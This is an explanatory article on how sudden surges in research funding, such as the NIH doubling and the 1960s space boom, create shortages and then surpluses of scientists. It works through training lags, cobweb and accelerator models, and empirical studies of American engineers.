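# Boom-and-bust cycles in the supply of scientists after research funding surges

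## Why does the supply of scientists respond to money only after years?

Boom-and-bust cycles in the supply of scientists are swings in researchers' pay and job prospects that follow a sudden change in government spending on a field. A government can double a research budget in a few years, but universities need most of a decade to turn a new graduate student into a scientist who can run a project. At first, the extra money is therefore spread among roughly the same number of scientists. Pay rises, or laboratories compete for the scientists available, and students notice and enter the field. They finish years later, sometimes after the money has stopped growing. The United States went through versions of this cycle in the space and defence boom of the 1960s and again after Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical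 research, between 1998 and 2003. A government that suddenly spent large sums on AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, would face the same delay.

Here, a *funding surge* is a rise in a field's research budget that is much faster than its trained workforce can grow. The *training lag* is the number of years between deciding to enter a field and becoming a qualified researcher in it.

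### From first degree to independent post

The lag is shortest in fields that require only a first degree. An American engineer can start work with a bachelor's degree, which takes about four years. In *Demand and Supply*, the economists Blank and Stigler (1957) wrote that the size of a graduating class depends on what students expected from the profession three or four years earlier.

Biomedical scientists take far longer to train because they need a doctorate after their bachelor's degree. The median biomedical graduate of 2024 had spent 5.7 years in the doctoral programme and 6.4 years in graduate school altogether, since some students take a master's degree elsewhere first. These figures come from *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which draws on an annual census of new American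 doctorates. In 1994 the graduate-school figure was 7.3 years. The median age of new biomedical doctorate recipients in 2024 was 30.4, according to the NCSES's *Biological and biomedical sciences research doctorate recipients*.

After the doctorate, most biologists take a postdoc, a temporary research job usually funded by a senior scientist's grant. Cheng (2023), in *What's another year?*, followed the careers of 135,599 American doctorate holders in science and engineering and found that over 60 per cent of biologists who graduated between 2000 and 2013 went straight into a postdoc, against 20 per cent in the 1950s. Across all the sciences, people who took postdocs spent an average of 2.7 years in them. *Where Do Proteomics People Come from?*, an article on the workforce in one branch of biology, gives 3.7 years for the life sciences, and a total of 13.4 years from the start of college.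 Cheng found that graduate school and postdoc together took an average of 9.1 years before a first permanent job. That average includes the roughly 60 per cent of recent graduates who took no postdoc, so a biologist who takes one should expect a longer wait.

Scientists become independent later still. In American biomedicine, the usual mark of independence is a first R01, the main NIH grant for an independent investigator's project. Its holder becomes a principal investigator, the scientist who runs the laboratory the grant pays for. NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) gives the median age at this first award as about 42, or 41 for people with a PhD. That is roughly a decade after the median doctorate at 30, though the two medians describe different generations and only a minority of PhDs ever get an R01. *Becoming Biomedical Faculty* reports that 15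 per cent of biomedical PhDs obtain any tenure-track post (a university job that can become permanent) within six years of graduating.

The training lag for biomedical scientists depends on whether the funder wants more laboratory work or more people who can lead their own projects. Graduate students and postdocs do much of the laboratory work while they train, and a new grant can put a student in the lab within a year. Training someone to lead projects takes ten years or more. Unlike an engineering firm that hires a graduate, a laboratory that takes on a doctoral student creates a future competitor for its own funding, because the student will one day want a grant too.

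### Stock, intake and elasticity

Economists describe a workforce as a stock with flows in and out. The *stock* is everyone working in the field. The *intake* is the number who enter it in a year, and the *attrition rate* is the share of the stock that leaves each year through retirement, death or a change of career. The three fit together in one line:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − attrition rate) + intake

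Supply also responds slowly because few people enter the profession each year compared with the number already in it. Blank and Stigler noted that new engineers in the 1950s came to less than 5 per cent of the profession annually. Even if every engineering school had doubled its graduating class overnight, which was not possible, the extra graduates would have added less than 5 per cent to the profession that year.

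*Supply elasticity* is the percentage change in the number of workers when pay changes by one per cent. Its value depends on how long after the pay change it is measured, as an invented example shows. Suppose a field has 100,000 engineers, and each year 4 per cent leave and 4,000 join, so the total is steady. Pay then rises permanently by 10 per cent. The rise persuades 20 per cent more students to enrol, they graduate four years later, and nothing else changes.

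| Years after the pay rise | Stock | Elasticity as measured then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 100,800 | 0.08 |
| 10 | about 105,000 | 0.5 |
| 20 | about 110,000 | 1.0 |
| In the end | 120,000 | 2.0 |

The students' response to pay is the same in every row of the table. It has no effect on the number of engineers for three years, and only a quarter of the effect has appeared after ten. With a lag of nine years, which is closer to the biomedical case, the workforce would be only 1.6 per cent larger after ten years. Economists therefore call the supply of scientists inelastic in the short run and elastic in the long run. A funder who spends much more in the first few years is mostly bidding for existing scientists.

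The example leaves out that higher pay may persuade some scientists to retire later, which lowers attrition and raises supply slightly right away. It also assumes that pay stays up, whereas in a real market the new graduates would push pay down again.

### What can move faster

The quickest way for employers to get around the lag is usually to recruit fully trained people from abroad. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* notes that foreign-trained PhDs accounted for most of the rapid growth in postdocs during the NIH doubling. Higher pay has less room to increase the supply of foreign students who train in the United States, because most of them already stay. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*, people on temporary visas earned 38 per cent of American science and engineering doctorates in 2024, and 61 per cent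 of those in computer and information sciences. Of the science and engineering graduates on such visas who had a job or postdoc lined up, 85 per cent were going to stay in the country, up from 75 per cent in 2004. In biomedicine and computing the figure was 90 per cent. Better pay cannot raise a 90 per cent stay rate by much, so any large gain has to come from recruiting people who trained elsewhere, which depends on visa rules as well as salaries.

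People also switch fields. According to figures Blank and Stigler collected, 14 per cent of American engineers who stayed in civilian life from 1939 to 1946 changed their branch of engineering, and 25 per cent changed industry at least once. Many trained people are outside the profession. Kuehn and Salzman (2018) report in *The Engineering Labor Market* that only 38 per cent of Americans with a bachelor's degree in engineering worked as engineers in 2013. Many of the other 62 per cent are not readily available, because they have built careers elsewhere and an employer would have to offer more than they earn there.

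Lowering entry requirements can bring many more workers into engineering. Kuehn and Salzman found that between a fifth and a quarter of working engineers have degrees in another subject, and nearly 12 per cent have no degree. In 1949 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted that there would be 450,000 engineers by 1960, but the 1950 census counted about 475,000 on a comparable basis. Blank and Stigler traced part of the error to people who had entered the profession without an engineering degree, probably several times as many as the bureau had allowed for.

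Very few people reach the top of biomedical research this way. Of the 1,735 people who won their first R01 or equivalent grant in 2025, NIH lists 77 with neither a PhD nor an MD, and that group includes dentists and veterinarians.

Finally, employers can use less of the scarce skill. Arrow (1958), in the RAND Corporation paper *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, gave the example of theoretical mathematicians. If they become expensive, an employer can replace some of their work with more computing. This eases the shortage of theoretical mathematicians but creates demand for electrical engineers and less qualified mathematicians. Arrow proved that, under his assumptions, pay then rises in all the connected fields, including those where demand had not otherwise grown. Employers can also use their existing engineers more efficiently. Each year's new entrants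 make up less than 5 per cent of the stock of engineers, so raising the output of existing engineers by 5 per cent adds as much as a whole graduating class.

### What economists mean by a shortage

Employers who cannot fill jobs say there is a shortage. Economists have been wary of that word since the 1950s, when the Korean War and then the Cold War made the supply of engineers a national security issue in the United States.

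Blank and Stigler distinguished three meanings of a "shortage" of engineers. The first is that the country has fewer engineers than it ought to have, for instance fewer than a rival power. Market data cannot settle whether this is true, and they set this meaning aside. The second is that employers want more engineers than they can find at the going wage. In a free market, employers should bid up pay until this gap closes, so it lasts only if something holds pay down, as wage controls did in the Second World War. The third is that demand is growing faster than supply, in which case engineers' pay should rise relative to that of other workers. Blank and Stigler chose this third meaning because they could test it.

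They concluded that there was no evidence of a substantial shortage, contrary to what the public debate assumed. Engineers' salaries from 1950 to 1954 were about a third lower, relative to the earnings of all wage and salary employees, than in 1929. Relative to doctors' incomes, they had fallen by 40 per cent by 1951. The Korean War caused only a small reversal. Starting salaries for engineers rose by 25.0 per cent between 1950 and 1953, compared with 24.8 per cent for accountants and 22.8 per cent for the average earnings of manufacturing workers.

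The test works only if employers compete on pay. Blank and Stigler argued that they did, since the largest private employer had only about 2 per cent of the country's engineers. A comparison with 1929 is good evidence of the long trend but weak evidence of whether employers were short of people for two or three years, and Blank and Stigler accepted that supply had briefly failed to keep up after 1950. Their data also end before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957.

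A group at RAND took the short run more seriously. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, set out to find in what sense a shortage could exist, and Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, gave the answer its name. A *dynamic shortage* is one in which pay keeps rising but trails behind a demand that keeps rising too. Arrow's paper of 1958 has the mathematics, for many linked markets at once. For a single market it reduces to this. Pay rises in proportion to the number of vacancies, at a speed k. Demand at any given wage grows by e posts a year. Each one per cent on pay closes m vacancies, partly because employers want fewer people and partly because more people apply. Vacancies then climb from zero towards a fixed level:

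vacancies = e / (k × m)

Suppose demand grows by 1,000 posts a year and each 1 per cent rise in pay closes 200 vacancies. Pay must eventually rise by 5 per cent a year to keep up. If employers raise pay by 1 per cent a year for every 100 vacancies, pay will rise that fast only when 500 posts are vacant, and vacancies will stay at 500 for as long as demand keeps growing. If employers reacted twice as fast, vacancies would settle at 250. Pay would eventually rise by 5 per cent a year in both cases, because that rate depends on supply and demand, not on how quickly employers react.

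The result helps explain the complaints of a shortage that Blank and Stigler's test seems to dismiss. When employers are slow to raise pay, many posts can stay empty even if pay rises only modestly, so the small increases after 1950 do not rule out a dynamic shortage. They do suggest that any shortage was mild or short, because years of unmet demand would probably have kept pay rising faster than in other occupations.

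A complaint about unfilled posts does not by itself prove a dynamic shortage, because the employer may simply be offering too little pay. Blank and Stigler noted that the US Air Force had kept the right to review the salaries its contractors paid, though they found no sign that it used this power vigorously. They thought that even slight use of it, without a similar review of job advertisements, would explain most of the flood of advertisements for engineers. In the 2000s, *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, a report from the US National Academies, raised similar concerns and called for more engineering graduates. Kuehn and Salzman found that median pay grew little between 2005 and 2014 in most branches of engineering. The clear exception was petroleum engineering, where pay rose sharply.

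### Two kinds of bust

The time it takes to train scientists delays the end of a boom as well as its start. A student three years into a doctorate will usually finish, whatever happens to the budget. American universities awarded 9,797 biomedical doctorates in 2024, after a median of 5.8 years in the programme, which implies about 57,000 people in training at any one time, before allowing for those who drop out. If funding stopped growing tomorrow, most of them would still graduate.

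Some busts start with a funding cut. Kuehn and Salzman point out that aerospace engineers depend on large military and civil aviation contracts. When a government cancels a programme, experienced engineers lose their jobs and compete with new graduates for those that remain.

Some busts happen without a funding cut. The budget levels off or grows at an ordinary pace, but the boom has already set the number of graduates, which exceeds what a steady budget can employ. Economists explain this mainly through the cobweb model, in which students choose a field by today's pay and arrive after it has changed, and the accelerator effect, in which a field needs a large intake only while it is growing. The signs are also less visible than mass redundancy. Cheng found that 47.5 per cent of American scientists and engineers who earned doctorates between 1960 and 1980 were in tenure-track posts ten years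 later, against 28.1 per cent of those who graduated between 2000 and 2013. Of the later group, 36 per cent were in industry by then, where pay was better on average, and many had first spent years in postdocs at an average of about $50,000 a year. The fall in the tenure-track share was so slow that it must have causes besides any one boom, but a surplus of scientists would show up in the same figures.

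A funder's promise not to cut funding can prevent a bust caused by cuts, but it doesn't reduce overshoot, which depends on how many students the boom drew in.

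## How can a funding surge produce a shortage and then a surplus?

The cobweb model and the accelerator effect both explain how a boom can draw too many people into a field. The cobweb model works through pay and the accelerator effect through the number of posts, so one funding surge can set off both processes.

### The cobweb

Economists worked out the cobweb model in the 1930s for farm products, because a farmer decides how much to plant at this year's price and sells the harvest at next year's. Science has the same problem with a longer delay. In the small version below, one period is one training lag, or about four years for an engineer. Each extra graduate lowers pay by one unit:

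pay = A − graduates

A measures how strongly employers want graduates, and it rises when the government puts more money into the field. Students look at pay when they enrol and graduate one period later:

next period's graduates = 20 + 0.8 × pay

The numbers are invented and the units do not matter. When A is 200, the market is in equilibrium with pay at 100 and 100 graduates per period, because exactly 100 students enrol at that pay.

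Now the government raises A to 236 and keeps it there. The next graduates enrolled before the surge, so there are still only 100, and this shortage raises pay to 136. Pay of 136 attracts 128.8 students, and when they graduate, pay drops to 107.2. The lower pay puts off the next students, so only 105.8 graduate and pay climbs back to 130.2. Each swing is four-fifths the size of the one before, and pay gradually approaches 120.

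Nobody in this case earns less than before the surge, but students who enrolled when pay was 136 and were then paid 107.2 earn about a fifth less than they expected. The outcome is much worse if A returns to 200 after one period. The 128.8 graduates who enrolled during the boom then face the old level of demand and are paid 71.2, nearly 30 per cent less than graduates earned before the surge.

| Period | Graduates (lasting surge) | Pay (lasting surge) | Graduates (one-period surge) | Pay (one-period surge) |
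|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 136 | 100 | 136 |
| 2 | 128.8 | 107.2 | 128.8 | 71.2 |
| 3 | 105.8 | 130.2 | 77.0 | 123.0 |
| 4 | 124.2 | 111.8 | 118.4 | 81.6 |
| 5 | 109.4 | 126.6 | 85.3 | 114.7 |
| In the end | 116 | 120 | 100 | 100 |

How low pay falls when a surge ends depends on the size of the class graduating then, so a longer surge does not always end more gently. If the surge lasts two periods, it ends as a small class graduates, and pay falls only to 94.2. If it lasts three, it ends as a large class graduates, and pay falls to 75.8. If it lasts until the market has settled at 116 graduates, pay falls to 84.

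Continued growth in demand can postpone the fall in pay. To hold pay at 136 when the first large class arrives, A would have to rise again, from 236 to 264.8, an increase four-fifths as large as the original surge.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) uses the founding of NASA in 1958 as its example of a surge. Employers complain of a shortage for about four years, until the students attracted by high pay graduate. Pay then drops, people start talking about a glut, and enrolment falls. The cobweb model is named for its diagram of this process, in which the path from one period to the next winds around the point where the supply and demand curves cross.

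The result rests on two assumptions. *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, takes them from a textbook by the Harvard economist George Borjas. The first is that the supply of engineers is fixed in the short run, which Borjas thought reasonable. The second is that students go by current pay and ignore the profession's pay history. He thought this more questionable, but he judged the evidence for cobweb cycles in many professional markets to be strong.

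### When the swings die out

Whether the swings shrink depends on two numbers. The demand slope is how far pay falls for each extra graduate, which is 1 in the example. The supply response is how many more students enrol for each extra unit of pay, which is 0.8. In every period the distance between pay and its resting point changes sign and is multiplied by the product of the two:

next gap = −(demand slope × supply response) × current gap

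If the product is below one, the cycles die out. If it is exactly one, they continue at the same size, and if it is above one, they grow. Suppose students respond more strongly, so that next period's graduates are 1.2 × pay − 20. With A at 200, the market still rests at 100. After the same surge to 236, pay runs 136, 92.8, 144.6, 82.4, 157.1 and 67.5, and each swing is a fifth larger than the last. No real market could continue like this for long, because pay would eventually have to fall below zero. The example is mainly a warning that a strong response from students, which a funder might welcome, also makes the market less stable.

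In percentage terms, the product near the resting point equals the supply elasticity of new graduates divided by the elasticity of employers' demand for them. Cycles therefore die out when students react less to pay than employers do. In engineering, employers' demand tends to make the cycles worse because, as Kuehn and Salzman note, firms cannot easily find substitutes for engineering skills and may drive pay up considerably in the short term.

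Recruitment from abroad makes the swings smaller. Suppose each unit of pay above 100 immediately brings in half a unit of foreign recruits. The surge to 236 then raises pay to 124 instead of 136. Pay drops to 111.2 when the larger class graduates, then settles near 115.7. The product falls from 0.8 to about 0.53, so each swing is roughly half the size of the last. The National Academy of Engineering made this argument about the United States, where Congress expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990. The academy expected faster cycles and smaller changes in pay because employers can bring in engineers on these visas within about a year.

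### Freeman's engineers

American engineering was a natural place to look for a cobweb cycle because its enrolment had swung widely. About 30,000 students started engineering degrees in 1950, 79,000 in 1957, 65,000 in 1962 and 80,000 in 1965. The number then fell to 52,000 by 1973 and rose to 115,000 by 1982.

The labour economist Richard Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, fitted the model to yearly data for 1948 to 1972. He had published an earlier version in a book in 1971. He did not ask students what they expected. He tested whether pay and enrolment had moved as the cobweb requires, using two relationships:

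first-year engineering students = a × engineers' starting pay − b × pay in other professions + c × last year's first-year students

engineers' starting pay = −d × number of new graduates + e × research and development (R&D) spending + f × output of durable goods

Durable goods, such as machinery and vehicles, represent industry's demand for engineers. The minus sign in front of d produces the cobweb because a large graduating class lowers starting pay, which discourages the next students from enrolling. The term for last year's students makes enrolment adjust over several years, rather than all at once as in the invented example.

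The best account of how well Freeman's equations worked is Syverson's master's thesis at Virginia Tech, *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market* (1988), which re-estimated and extended them. In Freeman's 1971 version, which used data up to 1967, each equation explained roughly 90 per cent of the variation in its outcome. Syverson could not reproduce that result. His fit was consistently poorer, few of his coefficients were statistically significant, and the coefficient on durable goods had the wrong sign. He blamed the quality of the data from just after the war.

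The 1976 version replicated much better, with Syverson's coefficients for the same years, 1948 to 1972, agreeing almost completely with Freeman's. R&D spending was the most important factor in starting pay and by itself accounted for 94 per cent of the variation. Some of that close fit arises because R&D spending and engineers' pay both rose through the 1950s and most of the 1960s, and two rising series will match closely even when neither drives the other. Their shared downturn in the early 1970s is more persuasive evidence of a link.

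Syverson then extended the data to 1984, covering the slump of the early 1970s and the much larger boom that followed. He measured pay in other occupations by the earnings of male graduates aged 25 to 34, a closer comparison for new engineers than Freeman's figure for all professionals. Every coefficient had the expected sign and was significant. The number of college freshmen added almost no explanatory power, and engineering enrolment had fallen in years when the population of 18-year-olds was growing, so demographic change was not the main cause of the swings.

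Syverson held back 1985 and 1986 to test the equation. Its prediction was within 0.2 per cent of actual enrolment in 1985 and 3.2 per cent too low in 1986. These errors are small, but simply repeating the previous year's figure would have missed by only 2.0 and 4.0 per cent. Since the equation includes enrolment in each of the two previous years, it was bound to follow a fairly smooth series closely. It did worse at some turning points. It was 15 per cent too low for 1970 and 14 per cent too high for 1973, when enrolment was at its lowest.

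In his final version, estimated on data to 1986, 1 per cent more R&D spending raises first-year enrolment by 0.35 per cent in the same year, and 1 per cent more graduates in the previous year lowers it by 0.26 per cent. If R&D spending rose permanently by 10 per cent, nothing else changed, and a fixed share of each entering class graduated four years later, enrolment would follow a cobweb pattern, swinging for more than a decade even though spending never fell. It would be about 8 per cent above its starting level in the third year. As the larger classes graduated, the gain would shrink to under 2 per cent by the eighth year, then return to 6 per cent by the twelfth and settle at a little over 4 per cent.

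Syverson's own forecast also contained a cycle, although he assumed that R&D spending and durable-goods output would both grow by a steady 2 per cent a year. It showed first-year enrolment rising from about 93,000 in 1987 to 114,000 in 1992, then falling to below 100,000 in 1997.

Freeman (1982), in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*, reviewed estimates for several professions, including his own for engineers. A 1 per cent rise in pay typically increased the number choosing a field by less than 1 per cent within a year, but by 3 to 4 per cent eventually if the higher pay lasted (the paper's abstract gives 2 to 3). If the whole long-run response came in a single period, swings in the market would grow unless employers' demand was at least as elastic. Enrolment adjusts gradually, so the response within one cycle is smaller, and Freeman concluded that the cycles in engineering die out.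 A funding surge is the kind of considerable shock that he thought was needed to make supply greatly overshoot.

The model explains the direction of the swings better than their timing. With a lag of four years, a pure cobweb peaks every eight years. Enrolment did peak in 1957 and 1965, but the next peak came 17 years later, in 1982. Changes in R&D spending must have caused much of this pattern, with the cobweb adding to it.

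A good fit also cannot settle whether students are short-sighted. Syverson compared Freeman's equations with the economist Peter Pashigian's model of the market for lawyers, which assumes that students do not misjudge future earnings in any predictable direction. The two approaches produced very similar equations for the number of entering students. Enrolment data alone therefore cannot easily distinguish myopic expectations from rational ones, so economists have had to look for other evidence.

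The cobweb model also leaves out most of the workforce, because only the graduating class affects pay. In reality, each class joins a much larger stock of working engineers. At the rate of entry in the 1950s, 28.8 per cent more graduates over four years would have added less than 6 per cent to the profession. The large swings in the example are therefore a better guide to starting pay, which Freeman measured, than to engineers' pay in general. Freeman's review also distinguished the number of entrants from the total supply, which responds much less because few established specialists retrain.

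In the model, pay also rises at once to the level that clears the market. If employers raise it slowly, as in the dynamic shortage that Arrow and Capron described, some of the shortage appears as unfilled jobs, and students get a weaker signal from pay. Syverson also counted only people who enter engineering through a bachelor's degree, and accepted that the model would be less appropriate if many came by other routes. Kuehn and Salzman found that many do, which is a reason to expect smaller swings than his equation gives.

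### The accelerator

The accelerator model needs no mistake by students. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, borrowed it from the study of business cycles, where economists use it to explain why investment is so volatile. A firm that wants a larger factory buys a lot of machines while it is expanding, and afterwards only enough to replace those that wear out. The two economists treated scientists in the same way:

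K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

K is the stock, I is the year's intake and δ (delta) is the attrition rate. This is the stock-and-flow relation from the previous section, used here to find the intake a field needs to reach a chosen size.

A hypothetical field of 10,000 scientists with annual attrition of 5 per cent needs 500 recruits a year to stay the same size. A funder decides to double the field in five years by adding 2,000 scientists each year. In the first year the field must recruit 2,500 people, 2,000 for growth and 500 to replace leavers. By the fifth year there are more leavers to replace, and intake reaches 2,900. In the sixth year the field has its 20,000 scientists and needs only 1,000 recruits to replace the 5 per cent who leave. Intake falls by about 66 per cent, although the budget still pays for all 20,000 scientists and no one in the field has lost a job.

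| Years taken to double | Intake before | Intake in the last year of growth | Intake afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 2,900 | 1,000 | 66% |
| 10 | 500 | 1,950 | 1,000 | 49% |
| 20 | 500 | 1,475 | 1,000 | 32% |

The fall in the number of recruits equals (1 − δ) times the number of scientists added in the final year of growth, so halving the yearly increase halves the fall. Governments usually raise budgets by a percentage, and a field that doubles in five years by growing about 15 per cent annually adds the most scientists in the final year. Its intake peaks at about 3,460 that year and then drops by 71 per cent.

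When a surge ends, intake falls by a larger percentage in fields that fewer scientists leave, so fields where people stay for life are the most exposed. If 10 per cent of scientists leave each year, intake drops by 47 per cent at the end of the five-year doubling, because many hires are still needed to replace those who leave. If only 2.5 per cent leave, it drops by 80 per cent.

The model assumes that recruits appear as soon as a post opens. If training takes time, the fall in intake produces a surplus of people. Suppose training takes five years, and the field fills its new posts during the five-year doubling with people from abroad and from other fields. Meanwhile, one student enrols for each current vacancy, so 13,500 start training in those years. They graduate in years six to ten, when only 5,000 posts open, so 8,500 of them have to find work elsewhere. If the field doubles over ten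 years instead, the same rule produces a surplus of 4,250 in years 11 to 15. The real numbers would be smaller because some students would drop out or choose to go into industry.

Freeman and Van Reenen argued that after the NIH budget doubled, much of the harm fell on newcomers to biomedicine, where laboratories rely on graduate students and postdocs for most of the hands-on work. In their account, a larger budget mainly brings in more trainees, and when growth stops, these trainees compete with one another for the same number of independent posts as before, or fewer.

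The accelerator model's largest omission is pay. It treats the target size of a field as fixed, so it cannot show a surge that goes into higher salaries for the scientists already there. Freeman and Van Reenen defended the emphasis on numbers for today's market. They noted that after Sputnik the supply of American scientists was mostly domestic, and a surge raised salaries greatly and drew in more American students. In an international market, they expected extra money to increase the number of scientists more than their pay. On that view, the cobweb model suits a closed labour market, such as defence work restricted to citizens, and the accelerator suits an open one.

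### Why a gradual rise usually costs less

Freeman and Van Reenen also argue against surges because of *adjustment costs*, the costs of changing size rather than of operating at a given size. Laboratories have to find space, buy equipment, and recruit and train people, and established scientists lose research time to this work. The two economists assumed that these costs are convex, meaning they rise more than in proportion to the size of the change. In their example, building five new laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as building one.

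Economists often assume that adjustment costs are quadratic, so doubling the yearly change quadruples the yearly cost. Suppose that adding 1,000 scientists in a year costs $10 million in disruption. Adding 2,000 then costs $40 million, so the five-year doubling costs $200 million in total. The ten-year doubling costs $10 million a year, or $100 million in total, and a one-year doubling would cost $1 billion. Spreading the same growth over twice the time halves the total cost, so the cheapest way to reach the new size is to grow slowly. Freeman and Van Reenen compared such a path with a stylised version of the NIH doubling and concluded that the loss from the surge could be substantial, but they did not quantify it.

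The argument depends on how costs vary with the speed of the increase. Freeman and Van Reenen pointed out that if R&D spending were mainly a fixed, unrecoverable cost, a sudden jump would be best, because the funder would gain nothing by spreading the increase over time. They thought this unlikely for research as a whole, citing several studies that found substantial adjustment costs for R&D compared with other kinds of investment. At least some of that evidence comes from companies, including a panel of small high-tech firms, and costs may differ for a university laboratory that expands by taking on students.

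A slower rise also delays the research. In the invented example, the five-year doubling provides 180,000 scientist-years of work over the first ten years, and the ten-year doubling provides 155,000. The extra 25,000 scientist-years add $100 million in adjustment costs, or $4,000 each on top of salaries. That could be good value if the work is urgent, though it doesn't include the losses of graduates who cannot find posts.

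Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledged that, apart from ordinary discounting of future benefits, their analysis ignored any advantage in getting results early, such as discoveries that make later research more productive. They argued that these gains must eventually diminish, so rising adjustment costs outweigh the benefit of going any faster. This shows that there is a limit to how fast funding should grow, but the limit could still be high. In their article in Issues in Science and Technology, *Be Careful What You Wish For* (2008), they accepted that a sharp increase is sometimes better than steady growth, but held that a gradual increase is generally more efficient.

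## Do students look beyond today's salaries?

The cobweb model assumes that students go by the pay they see when they enrol. If they forecast their pay at graduation instead, most of the swings disappear. In the previous section's invented market, if students know that the surge will last, they can work out that pay will settle at 120, and 116 of them enrol. Pay still jumps to 136 in the first period, but it then falls straight to 120 and stays there. If students know that the surge will last only one period, they expect pay of 100, and the usual 100 enrol.

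Economists call such forecasts *rational expectations*, meaning that students use all the information they have and do not consistently guess too high or too low. They can still be wrong about what the funder will do. If they expect the surge to last and it ends after one period, 116 graduates enter the market when demand is back at its old level, and pay falls to 84. The table gives pay when the first students to enrol during the surge graduate.

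| The surge | Students go by current pay | Students forecast correctly | Students forecast the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts | 107.2 | 120 | 136 |
| Ends after one period | 71.2 | 100 | 84 |

Students may also be unsure whether the surge will last. If they think it is as likely to end as to continue, 108 enrol, and pay is either 128 if it continues or 92 if it ends. Their forecast of 110 is right on average but off by 18 in both cases. An economist who watched only one such surge and saw pay fall to 92 could easily conclude that the students had not looked ahead. Students who look ahead avoid the overshoot caused by ignoring other students' decisions, but they can still overshoot by misjudging the budget.

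### Ryoo and Rosen's engineers

Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, built forward-looking students into a model of the American profession. (Kuehn and Salzman later used the same title.) In simplified form it has four equations:

pay = demand − a × stock

stock = s × last year's stock + students who entered k years ago

career value = the sum, over every year after graduation, of expected pay × β^(years from now) × s^(years since graduation)

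new entrants = b × career value + other influences on supply

Here a is how far pay falls for each extra engineer, s is the share of engineers who stay in the profession from one year to the next, and k is the number of years of training. β (beta) is the yearly discount factor, which is below one because people value money less the longer they must wait for it. The coefficient b measures how strongly students respond to career value. In this model, pay depends on the whole stock of engineers, not just the graduating class.

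Unlike the cobweb model, the equations imply that a crowded first-year class should deter the next year's applicants even while pay is still high, because forward-looking students take account of the people already in engineering school.

To estimate the model, Ryoo and Rosen combined data from the government's Current Population Survey, the Engineering Manpower Commission and the National Science Foundation (NSF) into series covering about 40 years. They measured engineering graduates as a share of all college graduates and R&D spending as a share of national income, so that general growth in universities or the economy would not drive the results.

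They also had to separate cause from effect, because pay influences enrolment and enrolment later influences pay. To do this, they used defence R&D spending from three and four years earlier, arguing that it shifted employers' demand for engineers and could affect students only through their career prospects. Economists call such a variable an *instrument*.

The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* discusses a version of Ryoo and Rosen's work, presented at a 1998 workshop, in which they tested whether students based their decisions on current pay alone, past pay, a forecast of future pay, or past pay combined with a forecast. They concluded that students look ahead, so enrolment should be less volatile than a simple cobweb model implies. Students responded strongly to career prospects, while employers' demand for engineers responded much less to the share of national income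 spent on R&D.

Ryoo and Rosen claimed only that a model in which students use "some forward-looking elements" fits the data "reasonably well". Their evidence counts against a pure cobweb model, in which students consider only current pay. It does not show that 18-year-olds forecast the engineering market correctly, and Ryoo and Rosen themselves doubted that young people have enough information to do so. Syverson's comparison of the two kinds of model is another reason for caution.

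Cycles are possible even if students look beyond today's salaries. *Cyclical Occupational Choice in a Model with Rational Wage Expectations* (Felderer and Drost, 2000) models workers who forecast wages rationally and can change occupation freely. The number of entrants can still rise and fall in cycles, depending on how employers combine workers in production.

### What a temporary surge is worth to a student

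The model also gives a simple measure of how much a temporary surge should matter to someone choosing a career. Suppose a surge adds $10,000 to engineers' pay today, and a share ρ (rho) of that gain survives each year. After k years of training, ρ^k of the gain is left. The student also discounts it by β^k for the wait. The first year's gain after graduation is therefore worth today's gain multiplied by

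(βρ)^k

and the same factor shrinks the gain in every later year of the career.

With a discount rate of 5 per cent, β is 1/1.05. If the surge loses a fifth of its remaining strength each year, ρ is 0.8, and about half is gone after three years. The factor is 0.76 for one year of training, 0.34 for four and 0.15 for seven. The next table converts this into money over a whole career, assuming that 5 per cent of engineers leave the profession each year and ignoring the effect of extra graduates on pay.

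| Years of training | (βρ)^k | Career value of the surge if it fades by a fifth a year | Career value if it lasts for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | $27,600 | $100,000 |
| 4 | 0.34 | $12,200 | $86,400 |
| 7 | 0.15 | $5,400 | $74,600 |
| 10 | 0.07 | $2,400 | $64,500 |

Few students who correctly expect the surge to fade enter a field with long training. Those who wrongly expect it to last overvalue the career, and the error grows with the length of training, from about sevenfold for a four-year degree to about fourteenfold for seven years.

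*Rosen Schooling Model*, a lecture from the computational economics teaching project QuantEcon, simulates the full model, including the effect of new engineers on pay. A rise in demand draws in fewer students when training takes seven or ten years instead of four. Enrolment barely moves when only 20 per cent of the rise carries over each year, because the factor for a four-year degree is then 0.0013, compared with 0.67 when 95 per cent carries over. If pay is very sensitive to the number of engineers, enrolment first rises and then drops below its starting level, even though every student in the simulation looks ahead.

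Well-informed students protect themselves from a short surge by not entering the field, which leaves a smaller surplus of scientists afterwards. But the funder then gets few new scientists from the surge.

### Schoolteachers and Canadian scientists

Schoolteaching is a good test of foresight because student teachers can estimate future demand from the number of children already born. Zarkin (1985), in *Occupational Choice*, found that future demand was important in decisions to qualify as a secondary-school teacher but not in decisions to qualify as an elementary-school teacher. One possible reason is that secondary demand is easier to foresee. Children who will enter secondary school in four years are already in elementary school, while some who will enter elementary school then are still toddlers. If so, students look ahead when information about future demand is easy to find, but information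 about future research budgets usually is not.

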